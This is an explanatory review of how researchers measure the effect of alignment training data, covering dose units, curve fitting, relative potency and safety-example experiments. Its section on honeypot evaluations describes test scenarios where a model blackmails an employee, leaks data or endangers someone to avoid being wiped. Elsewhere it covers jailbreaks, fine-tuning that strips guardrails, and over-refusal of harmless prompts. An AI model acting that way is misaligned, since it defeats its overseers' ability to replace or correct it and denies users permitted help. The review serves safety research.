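# Measuring How Much Alignment Data Changes a Model: Dose-Response Curves, Base Models and Persistence

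## What it means to measure a dose of alignment data

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Alignment data is the part of the training data that developers include to change how the model behaves rather than what it can do. For example, it can teach the model to refuse to help with a crime, tell the truth, or accept human oversight. Developers collect or generate this data, train the model on it, and test whether the model's behavior has changed.

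A developer usually has more than one dataset to choose from and too little money to try them all. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a safety dataset of 2,400 examples and compared it with public datasets of 19,000 to 262,000. Fine-tuning on their dataset took 0.99 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour), while the training recipe published with the largest public dataset would have taken 289. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a 28-fold saving from swapping one alignment dataset for another. To act on such results, a developer has to know which dataset changes behavior more per unit of data, whether that holds for the model at hand, and how long the change lasts during later training on other things.

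### Where alignment data enters training

Developers build a language model in stages. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of data, largely text from the web. Midtraining continues this training on 100 billion tokens that the developers picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A short extra stage on long documents then produces the base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant.

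Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts it toward the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the larger Olmo 3 model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

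Alignment data can go in at any of these points. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put it into four of them in a single pipeline. They added 5 billion tokens of machine-written documents about well-behaved AI systems to 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, and added 500 million more to the 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. Then they fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and preference-tuned on 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them about safety. In RL, the alignment data doesn't have to include model answers. The simplest safety environments that Kutasov and colleagues used consist mostly of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing), along with a way to score the model's replies.

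The form of alignment data depends on the training stage. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a base model, generally before SFT and RL, on documents that look like pretraining text but contain alignment-relevant content. Such a document might be an article explaining why an AI system accepts being shut down. A fine-tuning example would show the assistant answering a user's question about shutdown.

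### Dose and its units

The dose is the amount of alignment data used in training, and it is hard to interpret without a unit. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 articles of 2,000 tokens each, and another has 1,000 short chats in which the assistant's reply is 80 tokens long. The doses are equal if we count examples, but the first is 25 times larger if we count the tokens the model learns to produce (2 million versus 80,000).

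Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward compassion for animals, once with about 2,500 documents and once with about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs. Fine-tuning on chats normally computes the training error only on the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens here, so the chat model learned from 0.19 million relevant tokens and the document model from 5.12 million. On a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, the document model scored 76.8 percent and the chat model 40.4 percent. Documents had a much larger effect per example, but the result doesn't show which format has more effect per token, because the 27-fold difference in tokens might account for the whole gap. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the result as a comparison of two training pipelines.

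Chat transcripts can be longer than documents. The 10,000 transcripts in one of Kutasov and colleagues' datasets came to 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 each, longer on average than the fictional stories in another of their datasets. Example length also varies a good deal between chat datasets. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 167 tokens per training example and reports that one rival dataset used two to four times as many and another six to ten times as many. A dataset of 1,000 examples can therefore contain fewer than 200,000 tokens or more than a million.

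Token counts for the same data can vary widely. Baines and colleagues found that 164 fine-tuning examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of midtraining that pushed the model in the opposite direction. They report the size of those examples as 45,000 tokens in one passage and 80,000 in another. Only about 2 percent of each example was the assistant's reply, so counting only reply tokens would give roughly 900 to 1,600. The midtraining data is far larger by any of these counts, but the ratio between the two datasets could vary by a factor of nearly ninety.

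Dose can also be measured in computing time, which gives a different result. The 2,400-example dataset has 109 times fewer examples than its largest rival, and training on it took 292 times fewer GPU-hours. The second ratio reflects the rival's training recipe as well as its data. It also leaves out the cost of making the smaller dataset, which included paying for another language model to rewrite prompts and draft responses.

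The sensible unit for a dose of alignment data depends on what is scarce. If experts write every example by hand, it makes sense to count examples, because the developer pays for each one. If a model generates millions of examples, tokens or computing time are a closer measure of the scarce resource. Tokens also put documents and chats on one scale, though there is no particular reason to think that a token of an article changes a model as much as a token of a reply.

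### Response

The response is the behavior that researchers measure after training. For ordinary safety data it is usually the harmfulness rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, asked their fine-tuned models 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to flag unsafe answers. For some of the models they also ran a judge that decides only whether the model complied or refused, and the two measures did not match. They can differ because a model that responds to a question about poisons by explaining the danger and pointing to a helpline, for example, has neither refused nor done harm. In and colleagues call the compliance rate "harmfulness", so the word can refer to different quantities in different papers.

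A model can also be rated unsafe because it has lost the ability to answer questions, not because it is willing to help with a crime. For example, after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models answered safety questions with single characters, and Llama Guard marked many of those answers unsafe.

A model that refuses everything has a harmfulness rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that sound alarming. When Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on 2,400 purely safety-related examples, it answered unsafely about 2 percent of the time and refused 56 percent of the harmless requests. When they replaced half of the examples with harmless ones that sound alarming, it answered unsafely 4 percent of the time and refused 28 percent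 of the harmless requests. Most developers would accept that trade, but the harmfulness rate alone would show only the increase in unsafe answers.

Researchers use honeypot evaluations to test how a model behaves when it works unattended, with tools, and nobody has asked it for anything harmful, which neither measure covers. These are staged situations that give the model an opportunity and a motive to act badly. The one that recurs throughout this literature comes from Anthropic's 2025 case study of "agentic misalignment". The model acts as a company's email agent, with a goal in its instructions such as serving American interests. It reads in the inbox that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with senior management's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair unless he stops, or it can do its work and let the wipe go ahead. In other versions,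 it can leak proprietary data or put an employee in danger to avoid being replaced.

Researchers run the scenario many times and report the misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model takes the bad action. Kutasov and colleagues average the rate over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), and Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22 percent. Details that shouldn't matter can change the rate. In a version about sabotaging cancer research, the same model behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

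The term also covers milder tests. Tice and colleagues describe a situation in a few sentences, offer one aligned and one misaligned action, and count how often the model picks the misaligned one. Their 45 percent for an untreated model isn't comparable with Claude's 22 percent, because their test measures which of two described actions a model picks, not how it acts.

### Vertical and horizontal comparison

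A dose-response curve shows the rate of bad behavior (vertical axis) at each dose of a dataset (horizontal axis), with everything else in training held fixed. Datasets can be compared vertically, by how well the model behaves at a given dose, or horizontally, by the dose needed to reach a given level of behavior.

The size-matched tests in Li and colleagues are vertical comparisons, since they compare behavior at the same dose. With 2,400 examples, the Llama model gave unsafe answers 2.3 percent of the time when trained on a random sample of a rival dataset, and 4.4 percent when trained on the new dataset. But it also refused 52 percent of harmless requests with the rival's sample, against 28 percent with the new dataset, so the new dataset got the better overall score, which combines the two measures. Their headline result compares 2,400 examples with 262,000. Both dose and behavior differ,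 so this comparison is neither vertical nor horizontal. The smaller dataset got the better overall score (82 against 79 on the Llama model), which is impressive but does not make it 109 times as efficient. Perhaps 1,000 of its examples would have matched the rival's score, or perhaps no amount of the rival's data would match its score.

Horizontal comparison predates alignment data. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) compared adapting a language model to classification tasks with and without a written prompt. On one task, the method without a prompt needed 3,500 more examples to reach equal accuracy. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) varied the order in which a model sees preference pairs. For two models, training in stages of difficulty on 75 percent of the pairs matched or beat the standard method trained on all the pairs. The study tested only subsets of 50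 and 75 percent, so the break-even point could lie anywhere between the tested doses.

Horizontal figures also depend on what is counted in the dose. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models midtrained on documents about their intended principles needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach similar misalignment rates. Those ratios don't count the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents.

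Drug researchers have long made this distinction. *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*, a primer for eye doctors, separates potency, the concentration a drug needs for a given effect, from efficacy, the largest effect it can produce. One drug can be more potent while another has a larger maximum effect. *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder*, a review of possible treatments for addiction, points out that when treated animals take less methamphetamine at the only dose tested, the whole dose-response curve may have dropped or shifted to either side. A shift toward lower doses would mean that the treatment had made methamphetamine more potent. Alignment data may not behave like a drug in other respects, but comparing datasets at a single dose also can't distinguish one that takes effect with less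 data from one that has a larger maximum effect.

### Across distributions

The curves also depend on the test. An in-distribution test resembles the training data, while an out-of-distribution test can differ from it in several ways. In the midtraining study by Li and colleagues, the fine-tuning data consists of single-turn conversations. Their test, the email honeypot, differs in format (a long task with tools), in how the temptation arises (the model comes across it while working) and in stakes (behaving well means accepting replacement). The topic can also differ, as when researchers train a model on examples about animals and test it on examples about people.

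Whether a dataset seems to work can depend on how close the test questions are to the training data. Tice and colleagues generated documents to match 2,671 of their test questions but not for another 1,503. Documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment rate from 45 to 9 percent on the matched questions and from 40 to 6 percent on the rest. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent on the matched questions and left it at 40 percent on the rest. Training on near-copies of a test can also make the test less useful as a warning of misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues lowered the honeypot rate that way without improving the model on broader held-out audits.

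### The questions and the studies that bear on them

The developer needs to know the shape of the curve, whether the results transfer to other base models, and whether the effect persists. Measuring the shape requires training the same model on several doses of the same data. A horizontal comparison of two datasets, which compares the doses needed to produce the same effect, requires this for both. Experiments that vary the number of safety examples measure the shape most directly, and experiments that change the evaluation show whether the curve keeps its shape on a less familiar test.

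Testing whether a dataset's effect transfers across base models requires training each model on each dataset. Of the three random 2,400-example samples that Li and colleagues tested, the one from the largest dataset produced the best overall score on the Llama model and the worst on a Qwen model. The Qwen scores were all within a point of one another, however, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

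Measuring persistence requires training the model further on something else and then testing it again, along with a control model that goes through the same further training. Findings so far conflict. Tice and colleagues still saw a large benefit after post-training, but the advantage from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents was gone after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. Some experiments test persistence more harshly by mixing in a little conflicting data.

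Hardly any studies cover all of this, and the obvious reason is cost. Testing five doses of two datasets on three base models takes thirty training runs, and repeating runs to see how much the results vary by chance adds more.

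## Theory: how two data curves yield an efficiency ratio

Each dose requires a training run, so researchers usually test only a few. An efficiency ratio is the ratio of doses in a horizontal comparison, where two datasets produce the same level of behavior. The tested doses rarely produce exactly the same level, so researchers must fit a curve to each dataset's results to compute the ratio. Drug and herbicide researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of their method also works for training data.

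### The logistic curve and relative potency

Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe log-logistic curves as by far the most used dose-response models. The four-parameter version gives the average response at dose x as

response = c + (d − c) / (1 + (x/e)^b)

When the response falls with the dose, d is the response at zero dose, c is the limit the response approaches at very high doses, and b sets how steeply the curve falls between them. The half-effect dose, e, is the dose at which the response is halfway from d to c. Pharmacologists call it the ED50 or EC50. For alignment data, d is the misalignment rate of the untreated model and c is the floor.

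The half-effect dose depends on a curve's own limits. A researcher can instead find the dose that reaches an absolute target, such as a misalignment rate of 15 percent. Ritz and colleagues consider absolute targets usually more relevant when each observation has two possible outcomes, such as dead or alive. A misalignment rate also summarizes observations of this kind.

Relative potency is the ratio of two doses that have the same effect. It is a single number only if the two dose-response curves are parallel, meaning they have the same limits and steepness. On a logarithmic dose axis, one curve is then a copy of the other shifted sideways, and the size of the shift gives the ratio at every target effect. An efficiency ratio for two alignment datasets is a relative potency, so it too is a single number only if their curves are parallel.

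Jiang and co-authors note that the United States and European pharmacopoeias, which set quality standards for medicines, both require laboratories to evaluate parallelism rather than assume it. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, which concerns a cancer drug, statisticians had to show that two curves had equivalent limits and slopes before they fit both curves with shared values for those parameters and estimated the potency.

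*Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, which concerns an ingredient of whooping cough vaccines, shows how to run the check. Its developers at first relied partly on a test that accepted two curves as parallel unless there was enough evidence that they weren't, so noisy data could easily pass. They later switched to a test that noisy data fails, which requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the slopes to lie between 0.67 and 1.50, and the interval for the ratio of the upper limits to lie between 0.50 and 2.00. The choice of test matters for alignment data because, with few test runs, almost no two floors will differ significantly.

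### An example with two floors

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 40 percent of test runs before alignment training. Training on D million tokens of dataset A lowers the rate to 10 + 30/(1 + D/2) percent, and training on D million tokens of dataset B lowers it to 2 + 38/(1 + D/20) percent. Both curves are logistic with the same steepness (b = 1). Dataset A has a half-effect dose of 2 million tokens and a floor of 10 percent, while dataset B has a half-effect dose of 20 million tokens and a floor of 2 percent.

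| Target misalignment rate | Dose of A (million tokens) | Dose of B (million tokens) | B's dose divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 38.5 | 3.8 |
| 11% | 58 | 64.4 | 1.1 |
| 10.5% | 118 | 69.4 | 0.6 |
| 5% | never reaches it | 233 | none |

Solving each formula for the dose and dividing gives the ratio at any target rate y above 10 percent:

B's dose / A's dose = 10 · (y − 10) / (y − 2)

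The 10 in front of the fraction is the ratio of the half-effect doses. If the floors were equal, the fraction would be 1, and B would need ten times as much data as A at every target. With these floors, the ratio is just under 8 for the smallest improvements and shrinks toward zero as the target approaches 10 percent. The curves cross at 65.5 million tokens, where both datasets give a rate of 10.9 percent, and B gives a lower rate at every larger dose.

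The half-effect doses alone don't show how much more efficient A is than B, because A's brings the rate to 25 percent and B's brings it to 21 percent. Their ratio would make A ten times as efficient, a figure that no shared target gives. Dividing the improvement by the size of the dataset doesn't give a fixed measure of efficiency either, since A gains 7.5 points per million tokens at a dose of 2 million and only 0.5 at a dose of 58 million.

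This problem arises in herbicide research. *Relative potency in nonsimilar dose–response curves* (Ritz, Cedergreen and colleagues, 2006) shows that when the curves' limits differ substantially, the half-effect dose cannot be used indiscriminately to compute relative potency. The paper instead treats relative potency as a function of the response level. Farmers care about the dose that kills 90 percent of the weeds and the dose that harms 10 percent of the crop, and a ratio measured at half effect can be badly wrong at either level. Developers of language models have a similar problem because they usually want misalignment rates close to zero.

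An alternative is to compare the doses that take each dataset the same fraction of the way to its own floor. *Characterizing non-constant relative potency* (2011) argues that the choice depends on why the limits differ. If the difference is a property of the chemicals, it belongs in the comparison, but if it comes from idiosyncrasies of the data sources, it may make sense to adjust for it. Suppose that two laboratories test one dataset each, and one uses an automated grader that wrongly flags a tenth of good runs. The grader would raise that laboratory's floor whichever dataset it tested. When both datasets go through the same test, as in the example, the 10 percent floor is a property of A, and rescaling the curves would hide A's main weakness.

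### Formulas from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have their own ways to express one kind of training in units of another. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much Python code a model's earlier training on ordinary text was worth. They pretrained models on text and fine-tuned them on Python, and trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. They then calculated how much additional Python a model of the second kind would have needed to reach the same loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and when fine-tuning data is scarce it follows

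T = k · F^α · N^β

where F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters in the model. For text to Python, the fit gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, T was about 1,000 times F.

That multiplier isn't constant. Because α is well below 1, using ten times as much Python divides T/F by about 6.6. The formula also applies only up to about a tenth of the data that would bring the model to within 1 percent of its best possible loss. Well beyond that range, pretraining made the smallest models worse, so the ranking reversed much as in the invented example. For alignment data, T would be the amount of dataset B that has the same effect as a given dose of A, assuming that enough of B can match that effect. Hernandez and colleagues also warn that they measured transfer only to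 Python and barely tuned their fine-tuning settings. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) gives a later formula that includes a "transfer gap", the part of the loss that would remain for a given amount of fine-tuning even after unlimited pretraining.

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* draws straight lines between the measured points of each curve instead of fitting a formula, and finds the band of accuracies that both curves cover. It then divides the area between the curves within that band by the band's height, which gives the average horizontal gap in training examples. This result is a difference in the amount of data, not a ratio, and it depends on the band. In the invented example, the average gap is 12.7 million tokens over the band from 40 to 11 percent, but 4.7 million if the band stops at 25 percent.

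The method assumes that the two curves would meet with enough data, so it doesn't allow for curves that level off at different values. On one task, training without prompts never did better than guessing the most common answer, so the researchers could give only a lower bound on the advantage of prompts. Stretching or compressing the accuracy scale also raised the advantage on some tasks and lowered it on others. The choice of scale would matter for misalignment rates, because a drop from 2 percent to 1 percent is one point on an ordinary scale but a halving on a logarithmic one.

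Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, include the model in the formula. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization, and fitted

loss = K / (X^α · D^β) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, X is the size of the model (or another factor, such as the amount of pretraining data), and E is the loss that remains with unlimited data. On points left out of the fit, this version had an average error of 0.0048 when they varied model size for English-German translation, against 0.0079 for a version that adds the two terms. Predictions for the 16-billion-parameter models were sometimes well off, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to having only four smaller sizes to fit.

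If datasets A and B share α, β and E and differ only in K, model size cancels out of the formula, and B needs (K of B / K of A)^(1/β) times as much data as A on every model. If A's exponent for model size is larger than B's, A's advantage grows with the model. If their values of E differ, the ratio depends on the target again. An efficiency ratio measured on a small model is therefore valid for a large one only under assumptions that nobody can check on a single model. Zhang and colleagues used their fits to estimate the amount of data at which one fine-tuning method overtakes another, and found that this amount varied greatly between tasks.

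A power law of this kind also fails at very small doses, because K/D^β grows without limit as D approaches zero, while a real model starts from a finite loss. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on 200 to 1.6 million examples and found that the loss barely falls at first and then settles into a power law. They fit both phases with

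loss = K / (P + D^β) + E

where P stands for the relevant knowledge that the model already has from pretraining. The typical error of the fit was 0.007, against 0.036 for the ordinary power law. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases and attributes the early one to the model's starting point and the first steps of training.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P turns Lin and colleagues' formula into the four-parameter logistic curve that drug testers use. Its upper limit is E + K/P, its lower limit is E, its steepness is β and its half-effect dose is P^(1/β). Because the curve is flat at first, two datasets can have similar effects at small doses and very different effects at larger ones.

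### Whether the laws apply to safety behavior

Zhang et al. and Lin et al. measured loss on held-out examples of the task they trained on. This does not work for comparing alignment datasets A and B, because their held-out sets contain different text and the losses are not comparable. The comparison needs a common behavioral test. However, loss averages over every token, while a misalignment rate can depend on a few decisions in a long task. A small change in the model's probabilities might alter most of those decisions or none of them.

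All four formulas and the standard logistic curve also assume that more data always moves the response in the same direction. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless tasks such as mathematics, harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs (repeated passes over the same data) and fell in later ones. They weren't training on alignment data, but nothing rules out a similar reversal there.

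The evidence on safety behavior itself is thin. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how safety changes with scale, finds that most studies use two to five model sizes or mix unrelated models, and that they define "safety level" differently. It also cites a case in which ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. A change that sudden would appear on most dose-response curves as a single step between two doses, so the measured points would not determine the steepness or the half-effect dose.

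Logistic curves may still be right for misalignment rates, but they are a guess. Researchers can test the guess by fitting the curve to some doses or some models and predicting the others. Wu and Wei (2026) did this for a related problem in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags, for example, harmful requests. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models from five families, with ten amounts of labeled data between 32 and a million examples, and three seeds for each. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmless example above a harmful one, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

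For Qwen2.5 models with N billion parameters, on a task about telling true statements from false ones, the results follow two formulas:

floor = 0.15 / N^0.22

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · H / (H + D), with H = 3,400 / √N

The second formula is a logistic curve with a steepness of 1. In it, D is the number of labels and H is the half-effect dose. A larger model has a lower floor and a smaller half-effect dose. Across several tasks and model families, Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smaller models and recorded their predictions for the next larger model before measuring its error. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for a straight line drawn through the two largest models in the fit.

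The formula predicts error better than it predicts dose. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it gives a half-effect dose of 4,800 labels, while a separate fit to that model gives 8,200. For the largest, the figures are 400 and 240. A dose that is off by a factor of 1.7 barely changes the predicted error on the flat part of a curve, but it throws off an efficiency ratio by the same factor, because the ratio is one dose divided by another. The formula's constants also differ between model families. The 3,400 becomes 400 for Qwen3.5, so a researcher who switches families has to fit the formula again.

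Wu and Wei also found a real case of two curves crossing. They compared a simple harm-detecting probe that reads only the last token with a larger one that reads every token at every layer. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, laws fitted on smaller models predicted that the simple probe would be better up to 9,300 labels and the larger one beyond that. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. I know of no comparable prediction for misalignment rates. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, though, so the result doesn't show how much data it takes to change a model's behavior.

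*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), another study of probes, suggests that the half-effect dose depends heavily on the test. Checkervarty fitted logistic curves to 492 sets of results. The median half-effect dose was 22 examples for detecting high-stakes situations and 164 for detecting whether a reply follows the user's instructions. But instruction probes needed only about 11 examples when these were of the same kind as the test conversations, and roughly five times as many from a mixed dataset, because the other kinds of examples helped little. If alignment data works similarly, the efficiency ratio between two datasets partly reflects which one has more examples that resemble the test.

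### Conditions of a fair comparison

Smaller doses should be subsets of larger ones. If a researcher draws 1,000 examples and then separately draws 10,000, the difference in behavior reflects which examples were drawn as well as how many. Nesting the subsets removes that problem, but an unusually good first thousand then improves the results at every dose. Repeating the whole series with new random orders addresses this. Checkervarty drew eight samples at each size, and random sampling still accounted for about a fifth of the variation in half-effect doses.

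The training runs need several seeds for the same reason. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* used four runs per point and still found an advantage of 288 ± 242 examples on one small task. With one run per point, the measured advantage could have been close to zero or about twice the average.

Four or five doses are the minimum. The logistic curve has four parameters, so it can pass exactly through four well-placed points, which leaves no way to check whether its shape is right. Even a simpler curve can be hard to estimate precisely. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children*, a drug trial with four doses including zero, fitted three parameters. The 95 percent interval for the half-effect dose ran from 0.036 to 0.096 micrograms per kilogram. The dose with 95 percent of the full effect lay beyond the highest dose tested, and its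 interval ran from 0.114 to 1.948, a 17-fold range. Doses spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million tokens, cover both the steep part of the curve and the approach to the floor. The highest dose should be large enough that the curve has visibly flattened, because otherwise the floor is an extrapolation.

The researcher should also tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) separately at each dose, as Lin and colleagues did. Hernandez and colleagues mostly kept settings designed for pretraining, and on their small datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned rise. Leaving small doses untuned exaggerates how much data a model needs, and it also exaggerates dataset A's advantage if the settings happen to suit A. The researcher should tune toward a goal other than the final safety test, to avoid fitting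 the settings to that test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest a fixed capability goal, which works when the training data also teaches a task with checkable answers. For pure alignment data, the researcher could tune on a separate set of safety questions.

Researchers should report epochs and gradient steps (the individual updates to the model) because dose alone doesn't determine how much training took place. With batches of 16, three epochs take about 190 steps on 1,000 examples and about 1,900 on 10,000, so the larger dose brings ten times as many updates as well as ten times as much data. Holding the number of steps constant removes that difference but introduces another, because each example in the smaller set is then repeated ten times as often. Both choices are valid, but they measure different things, so ideally a researcher would try both.

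Both datasets should have responses of equal quality, preferably written by the same model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on their own answers to harmless questions were much less harmful than models fine-tuned on human answers to the same questions. If dataset A has both a new kind of prompt and answers from a better model, the efficiency ratio will make any effect of the answers look like an effect of the prompts.

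A higher cost per token can cancel a saving in the amount of data. If a token of A costs 6.5 times as much to generate as a token of B, A's advantage at the 25 percent target disappears, not counting the cost of training. The computation needed can also shrink a saving in data. Under Wu and Wei's laws, reaching an error of 0.13 takes 14,900 labels with a 7-billion-parameter model or 7,230 with one twice as large. When they estimated computation by multiplying labels by model size, the larger model needed only about 5 percent less, despite using about half as many labels.

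Finally, neither dataset's developers should have used the test situations while building it. Checkervarty searched the generated data for exact and near copies of test examples and found none. That search is necessary, but it doesn't catch a developer who reads the model's failures on a test and writes training examples to fix them, which would bias the ratio in favor of that developer's dataset.

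### Uncertainty near a zero rate

Even in a fair comparison, the ratio is an estimate, with uncertainty from both doses. Researchers can compute an interval with standard formulas or by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on random resamples of the runs. The errors combine on a logarithmic scale. If each dose is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, so a ratio of 6.5 could be anything from 2.4 to 17. Checkervarty's plot of half-effect doses leaves out the intervals that span a factor of 100 or more, so much larger uncertainty does occur.

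Low misalignment rates make the problem worse, because there are few bad events to count. If a model misbehaves in 3 of 300 runs, the measured rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. If it misbehaves in none of them, the true rate could still be around 1 percent. A researcher needs about 4,700 runs of each model to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from 0.5 percent.

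Many safety tests are already at this point. *HyperSafe* (2026), which presents a method for restoring the safety of fine-tuned models, reports a harmfulness rate of 0.0 ± 0.0 percent on one standard set of harmful requests. The ± is the spread across 12 fine-tuned models, not the uncertainty about the true rate. If two datasets both score zero on a test, that test can't rank them or give a ratio, even if they differ a good deal.

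Because the curve is nearly flat near its floor, a small uncertainty about the rate becomes a huge one about the dose. Suppose a researcher in the invented example knows the formula for A exactly and measures each rate from 1,000 runs. A measured rate of 25 percent has an interval of about 22 to 28 percent, which corresponds to a dose of A between 1.4 and 2.9 million tokens. A measured rate of 11 percent has an interval of about 9 to 13 percent. The corresponding dose starts at 18 million tokens and has no upper limit, because part of the interval lies below A's floor. Fitting all the doses together would narrow this range somewhat, but in practice the researcher also has to estimate the floor. A harder test, on which the models misbehave more often, might be better, though success on it may not mean the same thing as success on the easier one.

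## Experiments that vary the number of safety examples

Most researchers who have measured dose-response curves for safety data trained models on harmful requests paired with refusals. They usually found that the first few hundred examples produce most of the effect and that the curve is nearly flat by about a thousand. It is less clear how well that result generalizes to other data and other tests.

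### From 80 texts to 100,000 examples

OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes an early attempt to change a model's behavior with very little data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 80 question-and-answer texts of 40 to 340 words each. Solaiman and Dennison explain in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that 70 of the texts covered broad topics, such as history and government policy, and the other 10 covered subjects on which the models had done badly at first, such as what makes a person beautiful.

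Human raters scored 120 responses from each model for how well they matched the intended values. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals, and the effect grew with model size. The largest original model had the most toxic responses on average, while the largest fine-tuned model had the least toxic. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned another set of models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, and their toxicity fell between that of the other two sets. Some of the improvement therefore came from training on well-written text of any kind. The experiment tested only one dose besides zero, so it shows that a tiny dataset can have an effect but not how the effect changes with the number of examples.

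*LIMA* (2023) also tests a single dose. Its training set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples included only 13 about safety. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. With so few prompts, the true rate for malicious requests could be from about 26 to 88 percent.

Meta measured a dose-response curve for *Llama 2* (2023) by training versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of about 100,000 safety examples. Its researchers scored the responses with reward models, which predict human ratings. As the number of safety examples rose, the average safety score improved and the worst responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

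False refusals became more common too. Even at the full dose, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The curve plots average scores from Meta's own reward models, which don't convert into a harmfulness rate, so it is hard to compare with later curves.

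Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used much smaller doses in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They mixed 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model on each mixture. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. When trained without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand.

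Bianchi and colleagues found that harmfulness scores started to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. Results on general benchmarks held steady. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". They tested no more than 2,000 examples and did not establish whether larger models need more or fewer.

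### A plateau near 1,000 examples

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, ran a similar experiment on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They trained it on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples, each pairing a jailbreak prompt with a safe response, and then asked it 50 harmful questions, both directly and through two automated attacks that rephrase a question to get past refusals. The model gave far fewer unsafe answers after 1,000 examples than after 100. It refused slightly more harmless requests but lost no reasoning ability. They concluded that about 1,000 examples are enough.

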